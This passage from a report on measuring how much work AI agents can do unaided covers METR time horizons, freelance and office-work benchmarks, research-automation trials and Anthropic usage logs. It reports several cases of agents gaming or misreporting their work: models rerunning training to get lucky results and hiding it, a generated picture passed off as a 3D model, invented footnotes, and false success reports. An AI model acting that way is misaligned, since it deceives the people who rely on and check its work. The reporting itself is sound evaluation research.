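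METR accepts the point and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If the ratio from those few issues held generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work for an experienced maintainer. That large difference matters when estimating how much of a team's work an agent could take over. It matters less for the trend, because it shifts every model's horizon.

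The times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are. One correction lowered those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

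Leaving out failed human attempts causes an error in the other direction. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR's average excludes that attempt. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the failures raised horizons by 28–47%, and that a consistent error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on how METR averages its human times. METR may also have assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, which could change the trend too, but this hasn't been tested.

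### Clean tasks and automatic marks

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that grades the result, and most jobs aren't like that. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the difference by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as needing to coordinate with others in real time or having to use a limited resource. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered agents' success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for the task's length.

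Their reply to the objection is that agents improved on the messier tasks too. Between January 2023 and May 2025, the success rate on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half. That is reassuring about the trend within the suite, but it can't show what happens at a messiness of 12, because the suite has no tasks at that level.

Automatic marking causes the same two problems here as in software benchmarks. A program can pass code that a maintainer would reject, and training on tasks that a program can mark may improve models faster on those tasks than on other work. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) says that avoiding the second problem would require building more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard.

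METR's November update therefore included work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but they are close to what researchers do when they decide what to work on. A model may still need a person to specify its work, even if it can finish a week of well-specified coding.

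### Horizons in other fields

A model's horizon can vary widely between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. Horizons have also grown exponentially in the other fields METR studied, so the software trend may be a reasonable guide to how fast they grow elsewhere, even though their lengths differ.

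Human time isn't always a good measure of difficulty, even within software. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly follow the hours a job takes, so success should fall as price rises, and METR doesn't know why it didn't.

### What a 50% chance is worth

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks doesn't show whether an agent always completes the same half of them or has an even chance at each one. METR found a mix of the two when it looked at GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks it always passed could delegate those quite safely, and would gain little by retrying the ones it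 always failed.

Whether an agent that succeeds half the time is useful depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a job takes eight hours by hand, a person can reliably tell whether the agent's version is right, and a failed attempt is worthless. If the check takes one hour, trying the agent first takes an average of five hours (one for the check, and half the time another eight), which saves three. If the check takes four hours, trying the agent first saves no time. METR says that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before automating it is worthwhile, because failures have serious consequences or are hard to notice.

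METR can't measure horizons at success rates as high as 99%. It estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. To work out the time saved, researchers would need records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and repairing. METR's tests don't produce these records because the agents work alone.

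The lack of human contact also makes very long horizons hard to interpret. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues and a manager who changes the plan. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project either with the feedback an employee would normally get or with none. METR says its January suite can't distinguish the two, because none of the tasks involves an extended exchange with a person.

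## Tests built from whole projects and paid deliverables

METR needed tasks that a program could score, which ruled out most of the work clients pay for. Other researchers start from paid work, such as a floor plan, a sales forecast or a one-minute advertisement, and usually ask people to judge whether the AI's version is good enough.

### Paying the AI by the job

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the closest of these tests to the software benchmarks. According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), it has more than 1,400 real programming jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, with payouts totaling $1 million. In the coding jobs, the AI gets the request and the codebase and submits a patch, as in SWE-bench, but the tests operate the finished program as a user would. In the other jobs, the AI reviews freelancers' proposals and succeeds if it picks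 the one that the original manager picked. An AI that succeeds "earns" the price of the job. The leading models of the time failed most of the jobs.

The formula for the unaided completion share, *U*, weights each job by its price, so nobody has to estimate how long the work would take. But price didn't predict whether a model would succeed at these jobs, so the share of the money an AI earns should be close to the share of jobs it completes. The dollar total is easier to picture than a percentage, but it adds little information.

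### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers work beyond software. Its 240 projects came mostly from Upwork freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The professionals took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

The AI gets the client's brief and input files, and must deliver every file the client asked for. For one project, the only input is a recorded voiceover, and the AI must produce a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Three evaluators compare the result with a professional's work on the same project and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The project counts as automated if at least two of them find that the AI's work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues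 first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators would agree about borderline work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

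In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of all AI deliverables, missing parts in 36%, and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. Some deliverables had more than one of these faults. One video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Payment and completion gave different results here, unlike in SWE-Lancer. Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because it mostly finished cheap projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each automated 2.1% of projects, but Grok earned $858 and Sonnet $1,280. Each model succeeded on about five projects, so a single expensive one can change the ranking.

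Scores had risen a good deal by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's score was first reported as 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and the score would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the remaining projects.

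Working conditions improved along with the models. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July they had 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two. Nobody has measured how much each change contributed to the rise in scores. Still, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% with more time and better software, so those two changes probably don't explain most of it.

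Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until the judge's overall acceptance rate for four older systems matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. The judge ranked the models almost correctly but greatly overstated how much work they could finish.

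A bathroom redesign shows what such a judge can miss. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model of the room, but the picture came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and untextured. To discover this, a judge has to inspect the model in 3D software, which is the kind of computer work that AI agents still do poorly.

### Documents compared with an expert's

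OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office work. Professionals with 14 years' experience on average wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, in 44 occupations. The AI gets a request, often with reference files, and hands over a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation. One task is to prepare a quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer, using a price list and international standards that the AI has to look up.

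Experts in the same occupation then compare unlabelled work from the AI and a professional, and choose the better one or call it a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The blinding isn't perfect, since models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

On the 220 public tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original results, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham.

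A model's win rate can be much lower than the share of its documents that people could use, because a document can lose a comparison and still be acceptable. OpenAI asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 documents that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or worse, including about 3% for catastrophic errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new expert preferred the AI's version. The remaining ratings, nearly half, were for documents that were acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

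Nor does winning remove the need to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time a task takes if an expert asks the AI once, reviews the result and does the job by hand when it isn't good enough:

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

*M* is the AI's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the job takes by hand, and *w* the AI's win rate, which stands in for the chance that its work is good enough. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 took only about four and a half minutes, so without review or repair it was 90 times as fast as an expert. But its win rate was 39%, so *T*, the average total time with review and repair included, is about 360 minutes. An expert using GPT-5 would therefore be only 1.12 times as fast as one working by hand.

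If the review takes as long as before, even a 74% win rate would make the expert less than twice as fast. The formula slightly understates the speedup, because an expert could repair a weak draft instead of starting again. But it also leaves out the harm from any catastrophic mistake the reviewer misses.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The same models do far better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index:

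| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Mostly visual, audio and 3D projects | Mostly research and writing |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| What the judge decides | Whether a client would accept the project | Which of two unlabelled documents is better |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 71% |

Part of the difference comes from the standard of success. Both tests compare the AI with a professional, but a GDPval judge only has to prefer one document to another. An AI's report can win despite a weak section if the expert's report has a worse one. But a client who ordered a floor plan, furniture layouts and pictures of the finished room may well reject the whole project if the plan doesn't match the measurements.

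The type of work probably matters more. Brand and Burnham note that AI models are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out some of the work that AI does best. For example, it excludes back-end programming, which builds the parts of a website or app that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it on their web page. GPT-5.2's 2.5% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all remote work it could do, as is its 71% for office work.

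Project size alone doesn't convincingly explain the gap. GDPval win rates fall as tasks get longer, which fits METR's time horizons, but success rates on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects stay flat or rise slightly as the human time required increases. Models can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music that a skilled professional writes down quickly.

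Both tests provide all the necessary information at the start, while people at work often have to find out what a client or manager wants. This difference affects how well either score carries over to a job. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on GDPval requests cut to 42% of their length, which left out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. The model did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

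Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a small test in a real workplace, carried out after GPT-5.2 had matched the experts on GDPval. A researcher gave AI agents three jobs from Epoch and couldn't use any of the results:

- An interactive website for an economic model worked, but many of its predictions were wrong.
- An article still had so many small errors after about forty comments that the researcher preferred to rewrite it from scratch.
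- An agent copied the main text of an article into a newsletter but invented the footnotes.

The third job takes a person about two hours and needs very little expertise. The researcher spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each job, so someone more patient might have got better results. But a manager who has to spend much longer than that on instructions and corrections hasn't delegated much of the work.

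### Giving agents a research question

Unlike a freelancer working from a client's brief, a researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do such work, using the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public. Claude Opus 4.8 agents got a question, six days, $3,000 for running the model, computing power for experiments and internet access, and each had to write a complete paper. An author of the original paper then graded it as a conference submission.

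The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier research, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. Before the test, 9 of the 11 people who answered a survey question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent studied how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data that model is suited to. It tried six signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

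The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach to the question. But both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to disqualify them. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

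The agents also had some help from the researchers, who fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Asking for clearer writing is an intervention under the definition used here, so even an accepted paper would not have counted as unaided.

### Measuring part of a discovery

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, could score research with a number because their task had a measurable goal. They asked agents to invent a better method for post-training, the later stage of training that improves a model's behaviour or skills. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human method, SDPO, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. The score is:

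Share of the human gain = improvement from the agent's method ÷ improvement from SDPO

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO, the human-developed method. That share fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time, because GPT-5.6 Sol's method made training much slower. The improvement also seems to have come from copying existing methods, so it would not count as a discovery. Fable 5's method made no real improvement.

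Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better result by chance. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. A numerical target may have encouraged the inflated results, though the tests differ in too many ways to be sure. In either case, anyone who wanted to use the research would have had to check it closely.

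GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised the SDPO paper, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method. It still didn't match the original, so knowing the idea was evidently not enough.

### What partial credit is worth

Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring can give very different impressions of the same work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work, but Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

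A model may score 65% by meeting the easy requirements and missing the hard ones, so the score doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. That one wrong setting made the conclusion unsound, regardless of how good the code and presentation were.

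The two kinds of score can even rank models differently. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a benchmark of 122 public tasks, reports both a pass rate and a score that gives partial credit:

| Model | Pass rate | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, in the Codex agent | 29.5% | 58.9% |

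GPT-5.6 Sol passed slightly more tasks than MiniMax M3.1 Flash but scored ten points lower when partial credit counted. Someone who can use only finished work would have a slight reason to prefer Sol, but MiniMax might be better for someone willing to repair drafts, if its near misses are easy to fix.

Partial credit is most useful when agents fail almost every project. Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare pairs of AI deliverables and choose the one closer to acceptance. They converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. In the first results, the agents ranged from 411 to 509, and newer models generally did better than older ones, which would have been hard to see from completion rates of 0.8% to 2.5%.

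For judging delegation, though, the value of an unfinished project depends on how long it takes to finish. METR's reviewers thought that repairing patches that had passed the tests would take about a third as long as doing the whole task. The Epoch researcher would rather have started the article again. A checklist could give both the same score, although only the patches save any labour. The time people need to repair failures is therefore a better supplement to a completion rate than the percentage of requirements met.

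One weakness of completion rates is that they depend on which tasks stay in the test. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work, but the test no longer includes it, and every model fell short on the tasks that remain.

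## What usage logs show about work handed to agents

Researchers choose the tasks in a test, so the results can't show what people hand over to agents at work or how closely they watch them. AI companies can see some of that in usage logs, which record what users asked for, what the agent did and when users stepped in. Anthropic has published detailed figures from such logs. They show fairly clearly that people leave most of the detailed programming decisions to the agent and make most of the larger ones themselves. They are much weaker evidence of how often an agent finishes the job, because a log usually ends before anyone has used the result.

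### From private sessions to statistics

For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers don't read most of the sessions they study. They draw a sample, have Claude answer questions about each record, and publish only the totals for large groups. Each step can introduce errors.

For the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) drew a million random conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. All came from one week in November 2025. Each API record is one request and its reply, even if it comes from the middle of a long job, because the data doesn't link it to earlier requests.

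For part of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command). This gives extra weight to jobs with many steps. An agent that makes 200 calls in one job contributes as much to the sample as 20 agents that make ten calls each.

Claude then classifies each record by answering set questions, such as whether the task succeeded. Anthropic's researchers could check the Economic Index answers against human judgment only on a small set of chats that users had submitted with feedback and, for the API, on internal and synthetic data. They describe the measures as directionally accurate, meaning that a higher score usually indicates more of the thing measured, but the exact number may be off.

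*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how large classification errors can be. The researchers used a language model to look for breakdowns between user and agent in 20,574 publicly available coding sessions. In a second pass, the model checked each of its 29,896 findings against the evidence and kept only 54%. Without that check, the researchers would have reported almost twice as many breakdowns. In some of the rejected findings, the user had never complained, and the model had applied its own standard for how an agent should behave. In others, it had blamed the agent without seeing the files it needed to judge. Human experts accepted 93% of a sample of the remaining findings.

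Classification errors can also distort trends. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of successful sessions as successful but also gives that label to 20% of failed ones. If the true success rate rises from 50% to 90%, the measured rate rises from 57.5% to 87.5%, so a 40-point improvement looks like a 30-point one.

Anthropic discards small clusters of similar requests so that nobody can trace a result to a particular user. In the January Economic Index, a cluster needed at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts to be kept. This protection is sensible, but it hides rare uses, which may include some of the riskiest.

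### How long an agent runs before it stops

Run length is simpler to measure because it comes from timestamps and needs no classifier. In the autonomy study, a turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests the drop may have occurred because the new users who doubled Claude Code's user base by mid-February worked differently, and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

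The rise was smooth, even when Anthropic released new models. The company takes this as a sign that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. That is plausible, but nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so a small group of enthusiasts could have produced the whole increase.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in public logs. Its dataset has almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers chose to publish. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

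A longer turn doesn't always mean that the user delegated more. One version of Claude generates output 2.5 times as fast as the regular one. If a 40-minute turn were spent entirely on generating output, the faster version would do the same work in 16 minutes. Splitting a job among agents working in parallel also shortens the turn, while waiting for a slow test lengthens it.

Run length can't be compared with METR's time horizon either, because the time horizon counts human working time. It was nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 when Anthropic published the study. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days, or 16 to 24 working hours. Run length also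 includes turns that failed and turns that users cut short.

Anthropic warns that the two figures, 42 minutes and five hours, aren't directly comparable, but still cites them together as a sign of a "deployment overhang". Models may well be capable of more autonomy than they exercise in practice, but the difference between these figures doesn't show that.

### Approving less and interrupting more

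By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

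Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently once they know the tool. Someone who approves every action can object at each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. If a job takes 100 actions, a new user who approves each one makes 100 decisions without interrupting, while an experienced user who approves none and interrupts twice makes two. The experienced user interrupts more, but the agent takes far more actions between human decisions.

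Interruptions per turn can also rise because the turns are longer. A user who stops the agent in 5% of one-minute turns interrupts it once every 20 minutes of work, while a user who stops it in 9% of three-minute turns interrupts it once every 33 minutes.

Other explanations also fit the data. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more correction. Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. And users who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up.

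The interruption rate is also a poor measure of interventions. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in only 32%. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

Most corrections come after the agent has stopped. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Counting interruptions alone would miss about nine in ten of these objections.

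The two studies differ on whether Claude Code or its users stop the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that in the public logs it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. They appear to count only questions that Claude asks through a dedicated tool, which would leave out questions in its ordinary replies.

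On the API, Claude judged that a person was involved in 73% of tool calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. All three figures are upper bounds, since Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

Claude also rated the autonomy and risk of each API tool call from 1 to 10. Automated checks that a computer system was running properly averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. An agent can therefore work almost entirely alone on a task that would do little harm if it went wrong.

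### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) measures delegation by decisions instead of minutes. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier lists the meaningful decisions in each session and credits each one to the user or to Claude. The classifier separates planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

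On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This is probably the clearest description in any of these studies of what people hand over to agents, though it weights every decision equally, whether the choice is how a company will store its customers' data or which file to edit first.

A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. The number of actions per prompt was about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

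The amount of work done per prompt also rose with the user's expertise in the task, which Claude rated from the transcript. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules a Python script must follow. Prompts from novices led to about five actions and 600 words, and prompts from experts led to 12 actions and 3,200 words.

Much of that difference seems to come from what experts work on and which models they use. After Anthropic adjusted for factors like these, each step up the five-point scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions, compared with 2.4 times before the adjustment. The measure is also partly circular, because expertise is judged in part by how precisely the user gives instructions, and precise instructions probably help an agent keep going.

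Measured autonomy also depends on the product. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code with ordinary chat and Cowork, another of its products for long tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single prompt. Claude rated its own autonomy 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap was still 0.26 points when both used a Sonnet model. Average autonomy could therefore rise as people switch products, even if the models stay the same.

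### What counts as a successful session

The June study of Claude Code measures success in two ways. For *judged success*, a classifier reads the whole transcript and decides whether the user achieved their goal. *Verified success* also requires at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matches the work or the user's explicit confirmation.

The success rate depends heavily on how success is measured. Among sessions in which people in software jobs produced code, 89% were at least partly successful and 34% were verified successes. Many of the sessions without verified success may have succeeded without leaving evidence. Managers had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupational group, possibly because they are more likely to tell Claude when they have what they wanted.

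| Sessions or records | What success requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations, November 2025 | Claude judges the task complete | 67% |
| Single API exchanges, November 2025 | Claude judges the task complete | 49% |
| Claude Code sessions that produced code, by people in software jobs | At least partial success | 89% |
| The same Claude Code sessions | Judged success and hard evidence | 34% |
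| Public coding sessions in SWE-chat | A model's rating of at least 50 out of 100 | 87.5% |
| Anthropic staff's most open-ended tasks, May 2026 | Clear success without corrections | 76% |

Only the last row excludes work that a user had to correct, and its success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months. Classification errors of a few points can't explain an increase that large, although a change in what staff considered worth handing over could explain part of it. Earlier, from August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

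A model that judges success can only use what the user and agent wrote down, which is often very little. Tang and colleagues could see how only 9% of breakdowns ended. In 23% of breakdowns, the agent had misreported its work, for example by saying that something had succeeded when it hadn't. A model that accepted such reports would count failures as successes.

Some failures never reach the SWE-chat dataset. The recording software saves a log only when the user commits code, so a session may be missing if the user abandoned all of its work. The average rating was 73 out of 100, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would be 59 if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero.

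### Longer tasks and the choice of what to delegate

Anthropic used the January data to estimate how success rates change with task length. It grouped records by the tasks in O*NET, a US database of what people do in each occupation, and had Claude estimate how long a person would need. On the API, success fell from about 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell more slowly, and extrapolating the line puts the 50% point at about 19 hours. METR's horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the sample, was about two hours.

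The 19-hour figure describes a person and an AI working together. Users can divide a long task into smaller ones and correct each answer before going on, so the figure shows little about what Claude could finish alone. The 3.5-hour API estimate reflects less human help but is imprecise. The success rate changes so little with task length that a classifier that overstates success by only five percentage points could shift the estimate by more than an hour.

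Both estimates also depend on which tasks people choose to hand over. Suppose Claude succeeds at 90% of one kind of five-hour task and 10% of another, and the two are equally common at work. Claude would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of each. If users have learned the difference and bring three of the first kind for every one of the second, the success rate in the log will be 70%. When a better model arrives, users may bring more of the harder kind, and the recorded success rate could stay at 70%.

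People's choice of tasks can also make AI look less useful than it is. In METR's experiments, open-source developers have to do some tasks without AI. METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiments therefore miss some of the work where AI helps most, while usage logs miss work that people don't expect AI to do well.

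Counting failures also lowered Anthropic's estimate of how much AI could raise US labour productivity growth. The company had estimated that widespread use of current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. Multiplying the time saved on each type of task by its success rate reduced this to 1.2 points with the Claude.ai data and 1.0 with the API data.

Even the lower figures may be somewhat generous. By Claude's estimates, the average Claude.ai task would take a person 3.1 hours alone and about 15 minutes with Claude, so a success saves 2.85 hours. With a 67% success rate, Anthropic's method gives an average saving of about 1.9 hours, counting each failed attempt as zero. Subtracting the 15 minutes spent on each failed attempt lowers the average to 1.8 hours. If the user needed another half hour to check each result, it would fall to 1.3 hours.

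### Checking the method on METR's own staff

METR could look more closely at its seven staff members' transcripts than Anthropic can at its customers'. It estimated that they did their tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code. One model shortened the transcripts, then a second picked out the work that had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for it. Failed work, abandoned plans and time spent setting up agents counted as zero. METR then divided the total estimated time for each person's day by the time that person had spent working with the agents.

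It measured the person's time by counting ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. This method is practical, but it counts half an hour of reading code without typing as zero and a single short message as ten minutes. Dividing the estimated time without AI by the person's time still gives a better guide to delegation than run length, because the ratio rises when one person supervises several agents at once. In the most extreme session, someone sent two messages asking for a comparison of 23 software tools. The model estimated that the work would have taken 785 minutes without AI, 196 times the person's own time.

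METR compared the model's time estimates with 34 human estimates. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and most were higher. The comparison didn't directly test whether the model could distinguish success from failure. METR found that the model tended to count work as successful when a user quit without complaining.

The highest estimated time saving, 11.6-fold, came from one person who averaged more than two main agents at a time and used Claude Code for about 11 hours a day. The other six had estimated savings of 2.1- to 6.3-fold. When METR asked several of the staff how much faster Claude Code had made them, they all gave lower figures than the model's estimates.

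For one staff member, METR also compared the estimated hours of work with the number of lines committed each day. Line counts explained about 46% of the daily variation in estimated hours, so they were only a partial guide to how much work was done.

### A session is not a job

Almost all of these studies count sessions, conversations or single exchanges, none of which is a unit of work. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug, gives up, opens a new session and gets a working fix. The success rate is 50% by session and 100% by bug. If the user instead asks for five bug fixes in one session and the agent fails on the last, the session may count as only a partial success even though the agent fixed four. METR's method has this problem too, because the model assesses each transcript separately, so the method can't account for cases where one session repeats or undoes the work of another.

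Matching sessions to finished work is hard even with good records. Baumann and colleagues could match only 47.7% of their sessions unambiguously to the code that users committed. Epoch AI avoided the problem in its study of OpenAI's Codex by starting from pull requests, but had to guess how many hours people had spent on each. Epoch AI spread their working time evenly over the days they contributed, and had no record of actual hours to check the result against.

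The June study also leaves out sessions in which no user takes part, although Anthropic describes them as a substantial share of Claude Code's activity. These sessions probably include some of the most autonomous work, so the finding that users make 70% of planning decisions doesn't cover everything people delegate to Claude Code.

A transcript also can't show repairs that somebody makes the following week. Anthropic doesn't know whether people used the code from these sessions or threw it away. In the public logs, only 59% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit.

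## From submitted code to merged changes and released software

A usage log usually ends when the agent stops, but people may still review the agent's code, release it and maintain it for years. Much of this later history is public for open-source projects, because GitHub keeps the discussion, edits and final decision on each pull request. These records are good evidence of how much AI-written work people accept and release, but weaker evidence of how much they had to correct along the way.

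### What can be measured after the agent stops

| Stage | What to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
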